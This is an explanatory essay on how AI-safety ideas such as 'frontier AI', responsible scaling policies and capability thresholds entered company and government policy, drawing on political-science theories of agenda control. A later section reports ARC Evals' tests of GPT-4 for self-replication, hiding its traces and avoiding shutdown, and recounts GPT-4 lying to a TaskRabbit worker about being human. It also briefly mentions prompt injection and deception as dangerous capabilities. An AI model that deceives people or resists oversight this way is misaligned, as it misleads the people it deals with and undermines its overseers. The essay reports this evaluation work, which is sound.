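# How Risk Frameworks from the AI Safety Community Entered Company and Government Policy

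## The ideas, the people behind them and two explanations of their spread

Between 2022 and 2026, companies and governments adopted a small set of ideas about managing severe risks from AI in company policies, summit declarations and laws. The ideas came largely from the AI safety community, meaning the researchers, nonprofits and funders who organised around catastrophic risk from advanced AI before most governments did. The four most important are the category "frontier AI", dangerous-capability evaluations, responsible scaling policies and capability thresholds.

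Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models, which proponents of the term single out because such models could have dangerous capabilities. The category is defined by ability rather than use, so it includes a leading chatbot that nobody has used yet and excludes a hospital's triage software, however much harm that software does.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as helping to build a biological weapon. Developers want high scores on most tests of AI models because those tests measure usefulness, but a high score on this kind of test indicates that the model could be dangerous.

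In a responsible scaling policy (RSP), a developer commits to tie further training or release of a model to protective measures that match the model's tested capabilities. Companies use various names for these policies, and "frontier safety framework" is the general term.

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards are required. Lawmakers have often preferred a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. This is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which a developer can estimate before the model exists.

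*Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* uses a hypothetical example to explain how such a policy works. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published it in September 2023 under its earlier name, ARC Evals. In the example, a future model could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory steps of making a bioweapon. The developer's RSP sets that ability as a limit and commits the developer to test for it. If the model has the ability, the developer must either prevent users from getting such help or not deploy the model, even internally. The developer must also protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) so that no malicious actor can steal them. Until it can do this, the developer should not develop further models with the same ability.

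The main dates:

- 2022: the Alignment Research Center, an American nonprofit, starts the evaluations team ARC Evals.
- March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4 and reports that ARC Evals tested early versions of it.
- July 2023: researchers from think tanks, universities and AI companies publish a proposal for regulating "frontier AI".
- September 2023: Anthropic publishes the first RSP, and ARC Evals sets out the general idea a week later.
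- November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit and announces an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models.
- May 2024: sixteen companies promise, around a summit in Seoul, to publish frontier safety frameworks.
- August 2024: the European Union's AI Act enters into force, with a compute threshold for the most capable models.
- September 2024: California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk from large models.
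- July 2025: the European Commission publishes a code of practice for general-purpose models, and two Chinese organisations publish a framework for frontier AI risk.
- September 2025: California enacts a narrower law, SB 53.
- 2026: debate in the American states reaches an audit requirement in Illinois, and August brings the date that the AI Act set for the Commission to begin enforcing its rules on general-purpose models.

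### The originators and the founding network

Only a few people did the early work. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the Alignment Research Center, and Beth Barnes led its evaluations team, which became independent as METR in late 2023. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank that began at Oxford University, produced much of the early writing on frontier regulation. Safety and policy staff at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic co-wrote some of the founding papers with people from these nonprofits, so from the start some of the people proposing the ideas worked at the companies that adopted them.

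In the acknowledgements of its RSP text, METR credits Christiano with much of the intellectual content and design, and thanks Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with framing and language. Karnofsky had co-founded Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mostly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. A footnote in the RSP text lists a California state senator, the British technology secretary Michelle Donelan, and Anthropic among those already discussing responsible scaling.

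"Founding network" refers to the early funders, organisations and individuals within the AI safety community who are connected by grants, jobs and personal ties. Many of them also belong to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good with the resources available and has treated AI risk as a priority. Plenty of people in the wider community have no such connections, and some of them oppose the network's proposals.

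A network also doesn't need a single plan. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) found that the American experts who helped spread the idea of nuclear arms control internationally were several factions with common ground against shared rivals. The RSP text shows signs of similar divisions. ARC Evals edited it a month after publication because readers worried that it presented RSPs as a good substitute for regulation or for an immediate pause in AI development, and the revised version notes that staff disagreed on both subjects.

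### Agenda control and persuasion

One explanation for the spread of the four ideas is agenda control, which is power over the questions and options people consider, as distinct from power over the decision they reach. On this view, the founding network's money, posts and near-monopoly on expertise determined which risks and remedies reached officials and executives, and the four ideas prevailed largely because the alternatives were never seriously considered.

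The other explanation is persuasion. On this account, people outside the network faced a new problem and adopted the ideas because they judged that the ideas served their own purposes. People in the network wrote and spread the ideas but did not control whether companies and governments adopted them.

If agenda control is the right explanation, the same officials, given the same facts but a wider circle of advisers, would have chosen substantially different policies, whereas if persuasion is right, they would have chosen roughly the same ones. Both explanations can be partly true, in different countries or in different years in one country.

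Political scientists have studied both halves of this for decades. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) objected that scholars of local politics looked for power only where somebody made a decision. They described "nondecision-making", the practice of confining decisions to safe issues by manipulating a community's dominant values, myths and procedures. In their example, taken from a study of a small American town, school administrators had real grievances but kept quiet because they knew that rural values prevailed, that the town settled everything by unanimous vote and that few professionals held leading posts. Since nobody ever ruled against the administrators, a count of decisions would have shown no conflict.

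In the same article, Bachrach and Baratz reserve "power" for a relationship in which two parties want different things and one gives way because it fears a sanction. Influence changes what someone does without a threat. Authority exists where a person complies because the demand seems reasonable by their own values, which is close to what persuasion means here. Authority is "false" when the person assumes that good reasons support a demand but they do not. This could apply to AI evaluations, since METR described the science of testing for catastrophic risk as very new and did not assume that reliable warning measures could be built. An official who adopted such tests in 2023 because they believed the science was settled was relying on a claim the testers had not made.

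*Introduction* (Haas, 1992), the opening essay of a journal issue on experts and international policy, offers a theory between the two explanations. It defines an "epistemic community" as a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging knowledge and a policy project. Such a community can gain influence when officials do not understand a technical problem well enough to tell where their own interests lie. They then ask specialists, who supply both the facts and a way of interpreting them. The AI safety community fits this definition fairly well on values and policy project, but less well on standards of knowledge, which were still being developed.

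Haas treats this as learning, because states come to pursue interests they had not recognized before. But he also calls control over knowledge a dimension of power, and he reports that in the cases of trade in services, nuclear arms control, whaling and the ozone layer, the experts' early framing led to the outcomes they preferred and excluded others. So even if AI safety researchers were found to have formed an epistemic community, that would not show whether their ideas spread through agenda control or persuasion. One study in the same collection, on the economists who helped plan the post-war economic settlement, found that expert agreement prevailed only in areas away from political conflict. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, observed that most of the research had been limited to groups of scientists and to single cases, which makes it hard to say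 what would have happened without the experts.

John Kingdon's 1984 account of American federal policymaking adds timing. Problems, proposals and political conditions develop separately, and change becomes likely when they meet in a "policy window", during which advocates can attach a ready proposal to an urgent problem. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that attention can shift quickly, while proposals take years to mature in what Kingdon called the "policy primeval soup", where a large policy community softens them until they are technically and politically feasible. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 opened a policy window. The founding network had been thinking about catastrophic AI risk for years and could offer drafts within months. This preparation gave it an advantage that required neither suppressing rivals nor having a better argument than theirs.

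Policy diffusion is the spread of a policy from one body to another. A review in sociology, *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (2007), sorts theories about its spread between countries into social construction, coercion, competition and learning. It places expert communities under social construction, as a source of norms. In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, Shipan and Volden (2008) use a slightly different list of four mechanisms and try to tell them apart in data on antismoking rules in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. A city learns when it looks at a policy elsewhere and judges that it worked. It competes when it considers whether it will lose business to neighbours or gain it from them. It imitates when it wants to resemble a larger city, regardless of the policy's effects. A state government can also coerce it. Shipan and Volden found evidence of all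 four. They point out that the mechanisms had looked the same in most earlier research, because each appeared as one government adopting a policy after its neighbour did.

Their account shows a gap in the persuasion explanation, because a government can learn in this sense only from a policy with a record of success. Antismoking rules had such a record. RSPs and capability thresholds had none in 2023, and the absence of a catastrophe is poor evidence that the policy meant to prevent it works. Early adopters may have found the reasoning convincing, but they could not have learned from results. Their account also implies that adoption outside the network isn't necessarily due to persuasion, since an outsider may have copied a prestigious government or kept up with a competitor.

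### Why personal ties cannot settle the question

The founding network has former grantees in government and friends on both sides of consultations, as a later section describes. Critics often point to these ties, but they are weak evidence of agenda control, because we would also expect them if the ideas had spread through persuasion.

By 2023, very few people had ever tested an AI model for dangerous capabilities, and most of those who had were in or near the network. A minister convinced, for whatever reason, that the state should run such tests would have hired them. A network bent on control would have tried to place the same people in the same jobs. METR openly hoped for something like this, writing that companies' experience with RSPs would give later regulators existing practices to start from "and people to hire".

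Someone may also find the arguments convincing first, and only then take a job at a safety nonprofit or apply for one of its grants. That person will later look like a connected person who favours the network's ideas. A tie that came before the conviction is better evidence of control than one that came after it, but the available records don't always include both dates.

Motives are hard to see directly, but Bachrach and Baratz thought researchers could infer them from conduct, as courts do, if they look closely enough. Haas describes two comparisons that help, one of policymakers in a single country over time and one between countries where an expert community was active and countries where it was not. The six tests below apply this comparative approach to the spread of the four ideas.

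### Six tests

| Test | Result that favours agenda control | Result that favours persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Did adopters have ties to the originators? | Adoption tracks ties; bodies with the same need but no ties hold back | Adoption tracks need; ties make little difference |
| Did unconnected or hostile actors adopt the idea too? | They ignored it or took only the label | They took the substance, without pressure |
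| Did the idea survive the departure of its carriers? | It lapsed or shrank once they left | Successors with no stake in it kept it |
| Who altered its content, and in which direction? | The originators made the changes or kept what they cared about | Others rewrote it for their own ends, sometimes against the originators' wishes |
| Did other proposals from the same network fail? | Few failed, even ambitious ones | Many failed, and the successes had backing elsewhere |
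| Were rival formulas available? | Usable rivals existed and got no hearing | Adopters weighed the rivals, or no usable rival existed |

The tests differ in strength. Ties are weak evidence unless one can compare connected bodies with unconnected ones that had similar reasons to act, and there were few such unconnected bodies in 2023.

Adoption by strangers or opponents is better evidence that an idea persuaded people, provided imitation and pressure can be ruled out. Shipan and Volden offer a rough test for imitation. Governments that imitate focus on the government that has the policy rather than on the policy itself, so they should show little interest in how it works or whether it suits local conditions. Imitation also faded faster than the other mechanisms in their data. By that reasoning, a Chinese laboratory or a hostile American administration that adopts an idea years after the first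 summit and reworks the details is more likely to have been convinced of something than one that repeats the wording within weeks.

It is easy to read too much into an institute's survival. Once a government has built an institute around an idea, staff, budgets and routines keep it going, and Haas expects institutions to preserve established patterns of cooperation after the distribution of power that first supported them has changed. Survival may therefore reflect inertia, or earlier influence that has become entrenched. It is more informative when a successor had the chance to abolish the institute and chose to keep it. Collapse is also ambiguous, because new governments discard their predecessors' projects for many reasons.

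Later policies and laws can be checked for alterations by comparing them with what the originators asked for. METR listed five components of a good RSP: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. The response component includes readiness to pause development if dangerous abilities outpace the safeguards. If a later policy or law keeps the vocabulary but drops the promise to pause, the network did not control the content. That would not show that persuasion decided it, because the company that removed the promise may simply have had more power than anyone else involved. On Kingdon's account, some softening is also normal, whoever is in charge.

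A high success rate is weak evidence of power if the proposals were written to suit the people deciding on them. Bachrach and Baratz take this point from the political scientist Carl Friedrich, who called it the "rule of anticipated reactions". A president who sends Congress only bills it will like sees them all pass, but this does not show power over Congress. The RSP proposal was partly written this way. It was meant to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it too early to worry, and it suggested a clause letting a developer continue scaling, as a last resort, if rivals pressed ahead dangerously. Its adoption therefore proves little about the network's control. Proposals for more demanding measures are better evidence, but their defeat after a long public debate shows only that the network could not dictate the decision, since the debate may still have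 taken place entirely on the network's terms.

The remaining question is whether there were rival proposals, which bears most directly on agenda control because a nondecision requires a proposal that was never decided on. There were rival terms. Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance* collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, and notes that the 2023 British summit was built around "frontier AI" while the EU's AI Act used "general-purpose AI". But the existence of other terms doesn't show whether anyone had a worked-out competing policy ready.

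The more serious rival was a different view of which harms deserved attention. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,780 papers on AI safety with 1,775 from the two main AI ethics conferences, both started in 2018. The ethics papers dealt more with injustice and tangible harms from AI, while the safety papers dealt more with anticipating risks from future capabilities. The study used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field, and classed 95.4% as disengaged. That figure overstates the hostility between the fields, because it includes technical papers that had no reason to mention the other field. But it suggests that officials in 2023 would have found few published comparisons of the two agendas.

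An established alternative therefore existed before "frontier AI" became an official category. Showing that anyone kept it off the agenda would also require evidence of who drafted the invitation lists and terms of reference, who asked for a place, and what reason they were given if refused.

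## "Frontier AI": how a research paper's category became an official one

People wrote about "frontier AI" for about five years before anyone defined it. Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023), an essay on a blog about science and society, traced the phrase through dictionaries, news archives and a database of journal articles. The Oxford English Dictionary has a 1955 example, about guided missiles, of "frontier" as an adjective for pioneering technology. The phrase "frontier AI" appeared around 2018, often in Chinese news sources. In March of that year, China Daily reported that the science minister, Wan Gang, wanted to train experts for "frontier AI-related science issues". The earliest journal articles in the search, from 2019, also had Chinese authors and dealt with medicine and finance.

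These writers meant research at the leading edge and didn't associate it with any special danger. The medical article did call for global governance of frontier AI, but because of ethical problems in health care. The phrase was in use well before 2023, but the search can't establish who used it first, since it covered only a few databases and returned hundreds of irrelevant hits for expressions like "the next frontier".

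In May 2023 Toby Shevlane and colleagues published a paper on evaluating models for extreme risks. They wrote about models "at the frontier" but also about "general-purpose AI systems", as *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* points out. That post, published later in 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, advised people trying to influence AI policy. When the paper came out, "frontier" still described a model's position relative to other models.

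### The definition of July 2023

*Frontier AI Regulation*, published by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues on 6 July 2023, defined "frontier AI" as "highly capable foundation models" that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Developers train foundation models on broad data and can adapt them to many tasks. The paper's examples of such dangerous capabilities were helping a non-expert make a new biological or chemical weapon, producing highly persuasive personalised disinformation, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks and evading human control through deception.

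The definition includes the word "could" so that rules would apply before anyone knew whether a model was dangerous. According to the paper, the models then in use did not yet have dangerous capabilities, but regulators should assume that the next generation might. The category may therefore have had no members in July 2023. The paper also excludes narrow systems, such as one that searches for toxic compounds, because their makers can foresee the harm and more targeted rules can deal with them.

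Most existing and proposed AI rules at the time dealt with uses of AI, such as policing or running a power grid. Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons why regulating uses would not be enough.

The "unexpected capabilities problem" is that developers may not know what a model can do. Overall performance improves smoothly as they add data and computation, but particular skills, such as modular arithmetic or answering questions in Farsi, have appeared suddenly. Some researchers dispute this, as the paper acknowledged. Users discover further abilities after release, by connecting the model to other software or asking it to reason step by step.

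The "deployment safety problem" is that developers cannot reliably prevent a released model from causing harm. Users find ways around a model's trained refusals, and an attacker can hide instructions in an email that an AI assistant will read and follow. Whether an output is harmful may also depend on context the developer never sees, since the same copywriting skill can be used for an office newsletter or a propaganda campaign.

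The "proliferation problem" arises because running a model costs far less than training it. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, so many more people could misuse one than could build one. They might get it through open release, theft or imitation. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within a week people had posted them on several websites.

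If a dangerous ability can appear unnoticed during training and then spread to criminals, a rule for hospitals or police forces comes too late and binds the wrong people. *Frontier AI Regulation* therefore argued that governments should intervene during development, which requires a legal category of models. The argument depends on dangerous abilities being likely enough to justify the burden, and the paper had little evidence of how likely they were. In a summary of the same title, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager (2023) described the probability for next-generation models as "ambiguous" but thought it high enough for targeted regulation.

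Anderljung and colleagues proposed three building blocks for this regulation:

- a process for setting safety standards, involving experts and other interested parties;
- ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, such as registration, reporting duties and protection for whistleblowers;
- means of enforcing the standards, possibly including licences to deploy or even to develop a frontier model.

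The paper conceded that its definition was "lacking in sufficient precision to be used for regulatory purposes", and suggested training computation as a first way to identify the models it should cover. That summer two American think tanks, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Center for a New American Security, held workshops on how to define frontier AI for regulation. According to CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier*, the participants included sceptics of frontier regulation, and staff from Microsoft and OpenAI served as technical contributors.

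### Did OpenAI coin the term?

The 24 authors of the July paper listed these affiliations, some of them more than one:

- AI developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Cohere For AI, the research arm of the company Cohere.
- Organisations in or close to the AI safety community: the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Convergence Analysis.
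- Other think tanks and nonprofits: the Brookings Institution, the Center for a New American Security, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, the Collective Intelligence Project and the Andrew W. Marshall Foundation.
- Universities and research institutes: Harvard and a network at its ethics centre, Toronto and its Schwartz Reisman Institute, the Vector Institute, Virginia, Washington and the University of California, Los Angeles.
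- A law firm, Akin Gump Strauss Hauer & Feld.

In October 2023 Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI, wrote that OpenAI had coined "frontier AI" and that the British government had "let the AI industry set the agenda". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches risks from AI, asked him for a source. The first proper definition Ó hÉigeartaigh could find was in the July paper, whose authors were "predominantly" from outside OpenAI. The blog Making Science Public records the exchange, which prompted its own search for the term's origin.

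Stilgoe was wrong about the phrase, which was in use by 2018. Ó hÉigeartaigh was right about the headcount, since four of the 24 authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation and a fifth worked on the paper while a contractor for the company. But the notes to Anderljung and colleagues credit three people with significant contributions that included writing and research: Markus Anderljung of GovAI, and Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe of OpenAI. OpenAI also published the paper on its website at the same time. Its staff therefore did much to give the term the meaning that Britain adopted.

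Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, who co-wrote the paper, expected this kind of criticism. In their summary, they wrote that the involvement of company staff naturally raised concerns about bias and that "this suspicion is healthy". They also listed regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator, among their open questions.

### From the paper to the British government

On 26 July OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft set up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the responsible development of frontier models. All but Anthropic had staff among the paper's authors. The Forum defined frontier models differently from the paper, as those that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models, so a company can apply the label to its own products without calling them dangerous.

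This also affected how people in the AI safety community talked. An expert quoted in *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* reported using "frontier model" sometimes, "especially since the announcement of the Frontier Model Forum". The post said that the term might make a speaker seem sympathetic to industry, that "frontier" was usually well received in Washington, and that one person associated it with American expansion and colonialism. People were choosing the word partly for its effect on an audience, and they had noticed that companies had already settled on it.

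When ministers announced Britain's Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, with £100 million in funding, they emphasised faster diagnosis, saving teachers' time and productivity, although its job also included the safety and reliability of models (UK government, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*). In June they appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair, and the announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, put safety research first. The July paper came out later, so it can't have started the Taskforce's move towards safety, though people who later signed it may have helped.

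The government renamed its AI taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) explained the new name by saying that more capable systems could increase threats to cybersecurity and biosecurity. The twenty-word definition that accompanied the name, quoted in UKTN's *Government AI taskforce appoints new members and rebrands* (2023), was identical to the one in GovAI's blog post of 10 July. Less than three weeks after the renaming, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) gave a different definition for the summit at Bletchley Park.

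| Definition | Which models | What sets them apart | Harm in the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues, 6 July 2023 | "highly capable foundation models" | "could possess dangerous capabilities" | "severe risks to public safety" |
| GovAI blog post by Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, 10 July | "highly capable foundation models" | "could have dangerous capabilities" | "severely threaten public safety and global security" |
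| Frontier Model Forum, 26 July, quoted by Making Science Public | "large-scale machine learning models" | exceed the most advanced existing models | none |
| British government on the Taskforce, 7 September, quoted by UKTN | "highly capable foundation models" | "could have dangerous capabilities" | "severely threaten public safety and global security" |
| UK government on the summit, late September | "highly capable general-purpose AI models" | do many tasks and "match or exceed" today's most advanced models | none |

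Twenty identical words can't be a coincidence, but we can't tell from the match who brought them into government. GovAI's authors had the Taskforce in mind, because they asked in their blog post how their scheme would fit into it. One of the paper's authors, Divya Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project, went to the Taskforce on secondment, but she had not yet started when the progress report of 7 September announced it.

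Repeating another body's wording within weeks looks like imitation under the rough test taken from Shipan and Volden. But officials rewrote the wording later that month, which suggests that they also thought about the content. They said the summit definition built on those of "various civil society and corporate actors", and its comparison with the most advanced models is close to the Forum's.

The change affects which models count as frontier AI. Under the July definition, a dangerous model stays in the category after newer models overtake it, but under the summit's definition it drops out. The summit's definition also includes leading models that pose no severe risk, which the July definition excludes. The Effective Altruism Forum post had warned that models behind the frontier could also be dangerous, partly because more people would have access to them.

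The summit's definition became standard in British government papers. The Government Office for Science (2023) called it "the government's chosen definition". After the summit, the UK government reported in the chair's statement that the signatories of the Bletchley Declaration had agreed "an initial mutual understanding of frontier AI". The European Union and 28 countries, including China, signed the declaration.

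Britain copied the proposal's definition of frontier AI exactly but did not adopt its regulatory building blocks, including legally enforceable standards with possible licensing, the part that would have burdened companies most. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) reports that the government refrained from regulating frontier AI development in 2023, and that the government elected in 2024 promised to fill the gap but had not done so by mid-2025.

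### The dispute over the Bletchley summit

The British government limited the summit of 1 and 2 November 2023 to two kinds of risk: misuse, for instance in biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control over advanced systems. The government left misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation to domestic policy and to international bodies such as the OECD and the Council of Europe. In *The AI Safety Summit and Frontier AI*, the law firm Bristows traced much of this focus to the July paper.

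This focus was new to British policy. According to Ritchie and colleagues, parliamentary committees and ministers concentrated on biased algorithms, data protection, market dominance and economic growth between 2016 and 2022. In 2018 a House of Lords committee judged the real risks of AI to be "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines, and proposed that Britain hold a global summit on the ethical use of AI by the end of 2019.

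Stilgoe called the risks on the Bletchley agenda "mostly imaginary" and wanted a discussion of people's actual hopes and fears. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI, accepted "frontier AI" as a convenient shorthand but worried that a definition based on extreme risks would exclude every existing system from international governance. This concern applies more to the July definition than to the summit's, since *Frontier AI*, the UK government's discussion paper for the summit, counted the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as frontier AI.

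Oliver Marsh of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch complained in *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, the week after the summit, that well-funded organisations with ties to technology companies were already promoting concern about future risks. He didn't object to governments thinking about those risks too, but he thought a government could have acted as a counterweight by giving its attention to welfare claimants and other people whom automated decisions already harm. He compared the €113 million that technology companies spent on lobbying the EU in a year with the roughly €2 million that one of the main funds for European civil society work on AI had to give. The resources were very unequal, but these figures concern lobbying in Brussels and aren't evidence of who set the summit's scope in London.

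Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, answered such criticism by saying that nobody had done in-depth work solely on the frontier. In *After the Summit*, Hawes and Hall (2023) also defended the organisers, but with more reservations. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton University, had just joined a United Nations advisory body on AI. She and Ben Hawes thought it reasonable to suspect that technology companies had influenced the summit's focus. But they pointed out that no other forum seemed about to take up long-term risks, and they saw no clear sign that the summit had held back work on nearer-term ones. They found it harder to defend the absence of many human rights groups.

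Later events have most weakened the objection that the risks are "mostly imaginary". *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) reported that by May 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were restricting access to their latest models because the models were so effective at cyberattack and defence. This doesn't weaken Marsh's objection, which doesn't depend on whether the risks are real.

The government published the summit's five objectives on 4 September, the day it began formal talks with other countries and "frontier AI organisations", according to UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023). The first three objectives already referred to frontier AI. The official events with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade body techUK followed in October. Critics could therefore comment at length on the agenda, but its main term was already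 fixed. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported calls to widen the agenda weeks before the summit opened.

The government announced the exclusions and gave a reason for them, so this isn't quite a nondecision in Bachrach and Baratz's sense. The ministerial statement mentions an "initial stakeholder consultation" before 4 September, and a list of its participants would be better evidence of control than anything in the later debate. The Bletchley Declaration did affirm the "necessity and urgency" of dealing with the critics' issues, such as bias, privacy and fairness, but left them outside its resolutions.

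### Later official categories

President Biden's executive order on AI, issued two days before the summit, used the term "dual-use foundation model". Its definition, reproduced in the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, is very close to the July paper's. It covers models that perform well, or "could be easily modified" to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. Its three examples are helping non-experts obtain weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyber operations, and escaping human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". Anderljung and colleagues had written "through means of deception and obfuscation". The order omits their remaining example, disinformation, and adds radiological and nuclear weapons and a minimum model size. Someone who worked on the order had very probably read the paper.

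The European Union's AI Act uses a different category, the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". A model belongs to it if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The definition doesn't list weapons or other dangers. The Commission can consider how many users a model has, whereas wide use was not a criterion in the July paper. That paper avoided the term "general-purpose AI" because the EU was already working with it.

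California's SB 1047 had "frontier" in its title but applied to "covered models". The version the state senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with a very large amount of computation and any model expected to perform as well as those. After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators removed the performance test and added a minimum training cost, so the bill no longer covered highly capable models that developers had trained efficiently. California's later law, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act also define frontier models by training computation, as Sexton explains, and neither includes an explicit power like the EU's to add a model because of what it can do.

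Lawmakers had good reasons to prefer numerical definitions. The Institute for Law & AI warned that a judge might not read "frontier AI" as specialists do, because courts in many countries give legal terms their ordinary meaning. But the amount of computation is only a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are themselves a proxy for risk. *Legal Considerations* cautions that definitions with several layers of proxies are particularly likely to stop serving their purpose.

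In current American usage, the definition of a frontier model no longer includes danger. Sexton, who works at the think tank Third Way, defines frontier models as the most advanced and capable "at a given time". In May 2026 he listed seven, from American, French and Chinese developers. He treats danger as a reason to regulate frontier models, and notes that agentic systems such as OpenAI's Codex, which use models to operate other software, are not frontier models and would not be covered by rules written only for models.

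## Dangerous-capability evaluations: from a nonprofit's tests to government institutes

Rules for AI models that could be dangerous require a way to identify those models. ARC Evals was working on this before "frontier AI" had an official definition, and OpenAI gave the team access to GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a long account of the model's risks released with the model, describes the tests.

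### ARC Evals' test of GPT-4

OpenAI was worried about "power-seeking". A capable system may gather money, computing power and influence because these help with almost any goal. ARC Evals tested a specific form of this by checking whether GPT-4 could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without human help.

A chatbot only answers messages, so the testers first had to turn GPT-4 into an agent, a program that takes actions. They placed the model in a loop that let it reason in writing, run code, read the output and hand work to copies of itself. They then tested whether this program, running on a cloud service with a small amount of money and an account for using a language model, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust. They also tested parts of the job separately, including carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an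 open-source language model on a new server, and hiding the program's traces on its current server.

In one task, GPT-4 needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. It messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring help with small jobs, and the worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The testers had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

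The exchange shows that an early version of GPT-4 could deceive a person when that helped with a task. But this was a single step, and ARC Evals found the model ineffective at replicating itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown.

OpenAI acknowledged that little could be concluded from this finding. ARC Evals had access to several early versions of GPT-4 but not the released one, which could handle longer texts and was sometimes better at solving problems. Both improvements were relevant to weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions. The testers also could not fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the task. OpenAI wrote that ARC Evals would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could make "a reliable judgement" about it, but the company released GPT-4 without waiting for either.

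Later that year, ARC Evals published its own account, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). The paper used the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for an agent's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new challenges "in the wild". The researchers built four agents and gave them 12 tasks under human supervision. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, but the researchers warned that these results set no upper limit on the risk. The released GPT-4 completed slightly more tasks than the earlier version, so OpenAI had been right that testing an early version wasn't enough. The team's announcement, *ARC Evals new report*, called the work a pilot study for the evaluations that safe development would require.

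Other specialists tested GPT-4 for OpenAI. To assess the risk from nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without making it less accurate. But many of its answers were too vague to use, its longer answers contained more mistakes, and the testers could not get it to engineer new biochemical substances. Outside cybersecurity experts found that it could explain some vulnerabilities in short pieces of code but was poor at writing programs to exploit them.

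One tester connected GPT-4 to chemistry databases and a purchasing tool, and asked it for a substance similar to a leukaemia drug. GPT-4 found alternatives that were for sale. When the tester ordered one, the supplier required a university or laboratory address, but the package arrived at the tester's home.

Dangerous-capability evaluation therefore had two sources from the beginning. The AI safety community asked about self-replication, while specialists in weapons and computer security asked a more practical question about how much a model adds to what an attacker can already do with existing tools. Even the term "red teaming", which AI companies use for many kinds of adversarial testing, comes from older fields. In cybersecurity, it means attacking a system as an enemy would, to find its weaknesses.

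### From a test result to a decision

Two months after GPT-4's release, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) set out what companies and governments should do with tests like these. Toby Shevlane's 20 co-authors included staff from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, and Markus Anderljung and Jade Leung, who also co-wrote the July paper on frontier AI. The paper called a risk "extreme" if it could, for example, kill tens of thousands of people, cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or lead to a war between states.

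The paper divides evaluations into two types. A capability evaluation measures whether a model can cause extreme harm, for instance by breaking into a computer network. An alignment evaluation measures whether it has a propensity to do so, and looks for behaviour such as resisting shutdown or pursuing goals that neither the developer nor the user gave it. Shevlane and colleagues expected alignment evaluations to be much harder. Testers can establish that a model has an ability by seeing it once, but they need evidence from a very wide range of situations to establish that it is well behaved, including situations where it has a real opportunity to do harm.

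The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities and says that there may be others:

- **Cyber-offence:** finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and evading detection once inside a network.
- **Deception:** constructing believable lies, keeping track of what to withhold, and impersonating a human.
- **Persuasion and manipulation:** changing people's beliefs, or getting them to do things they otherwise wouldn't.
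- **Political strategy:** planning how to gain and use political influence among many actors.
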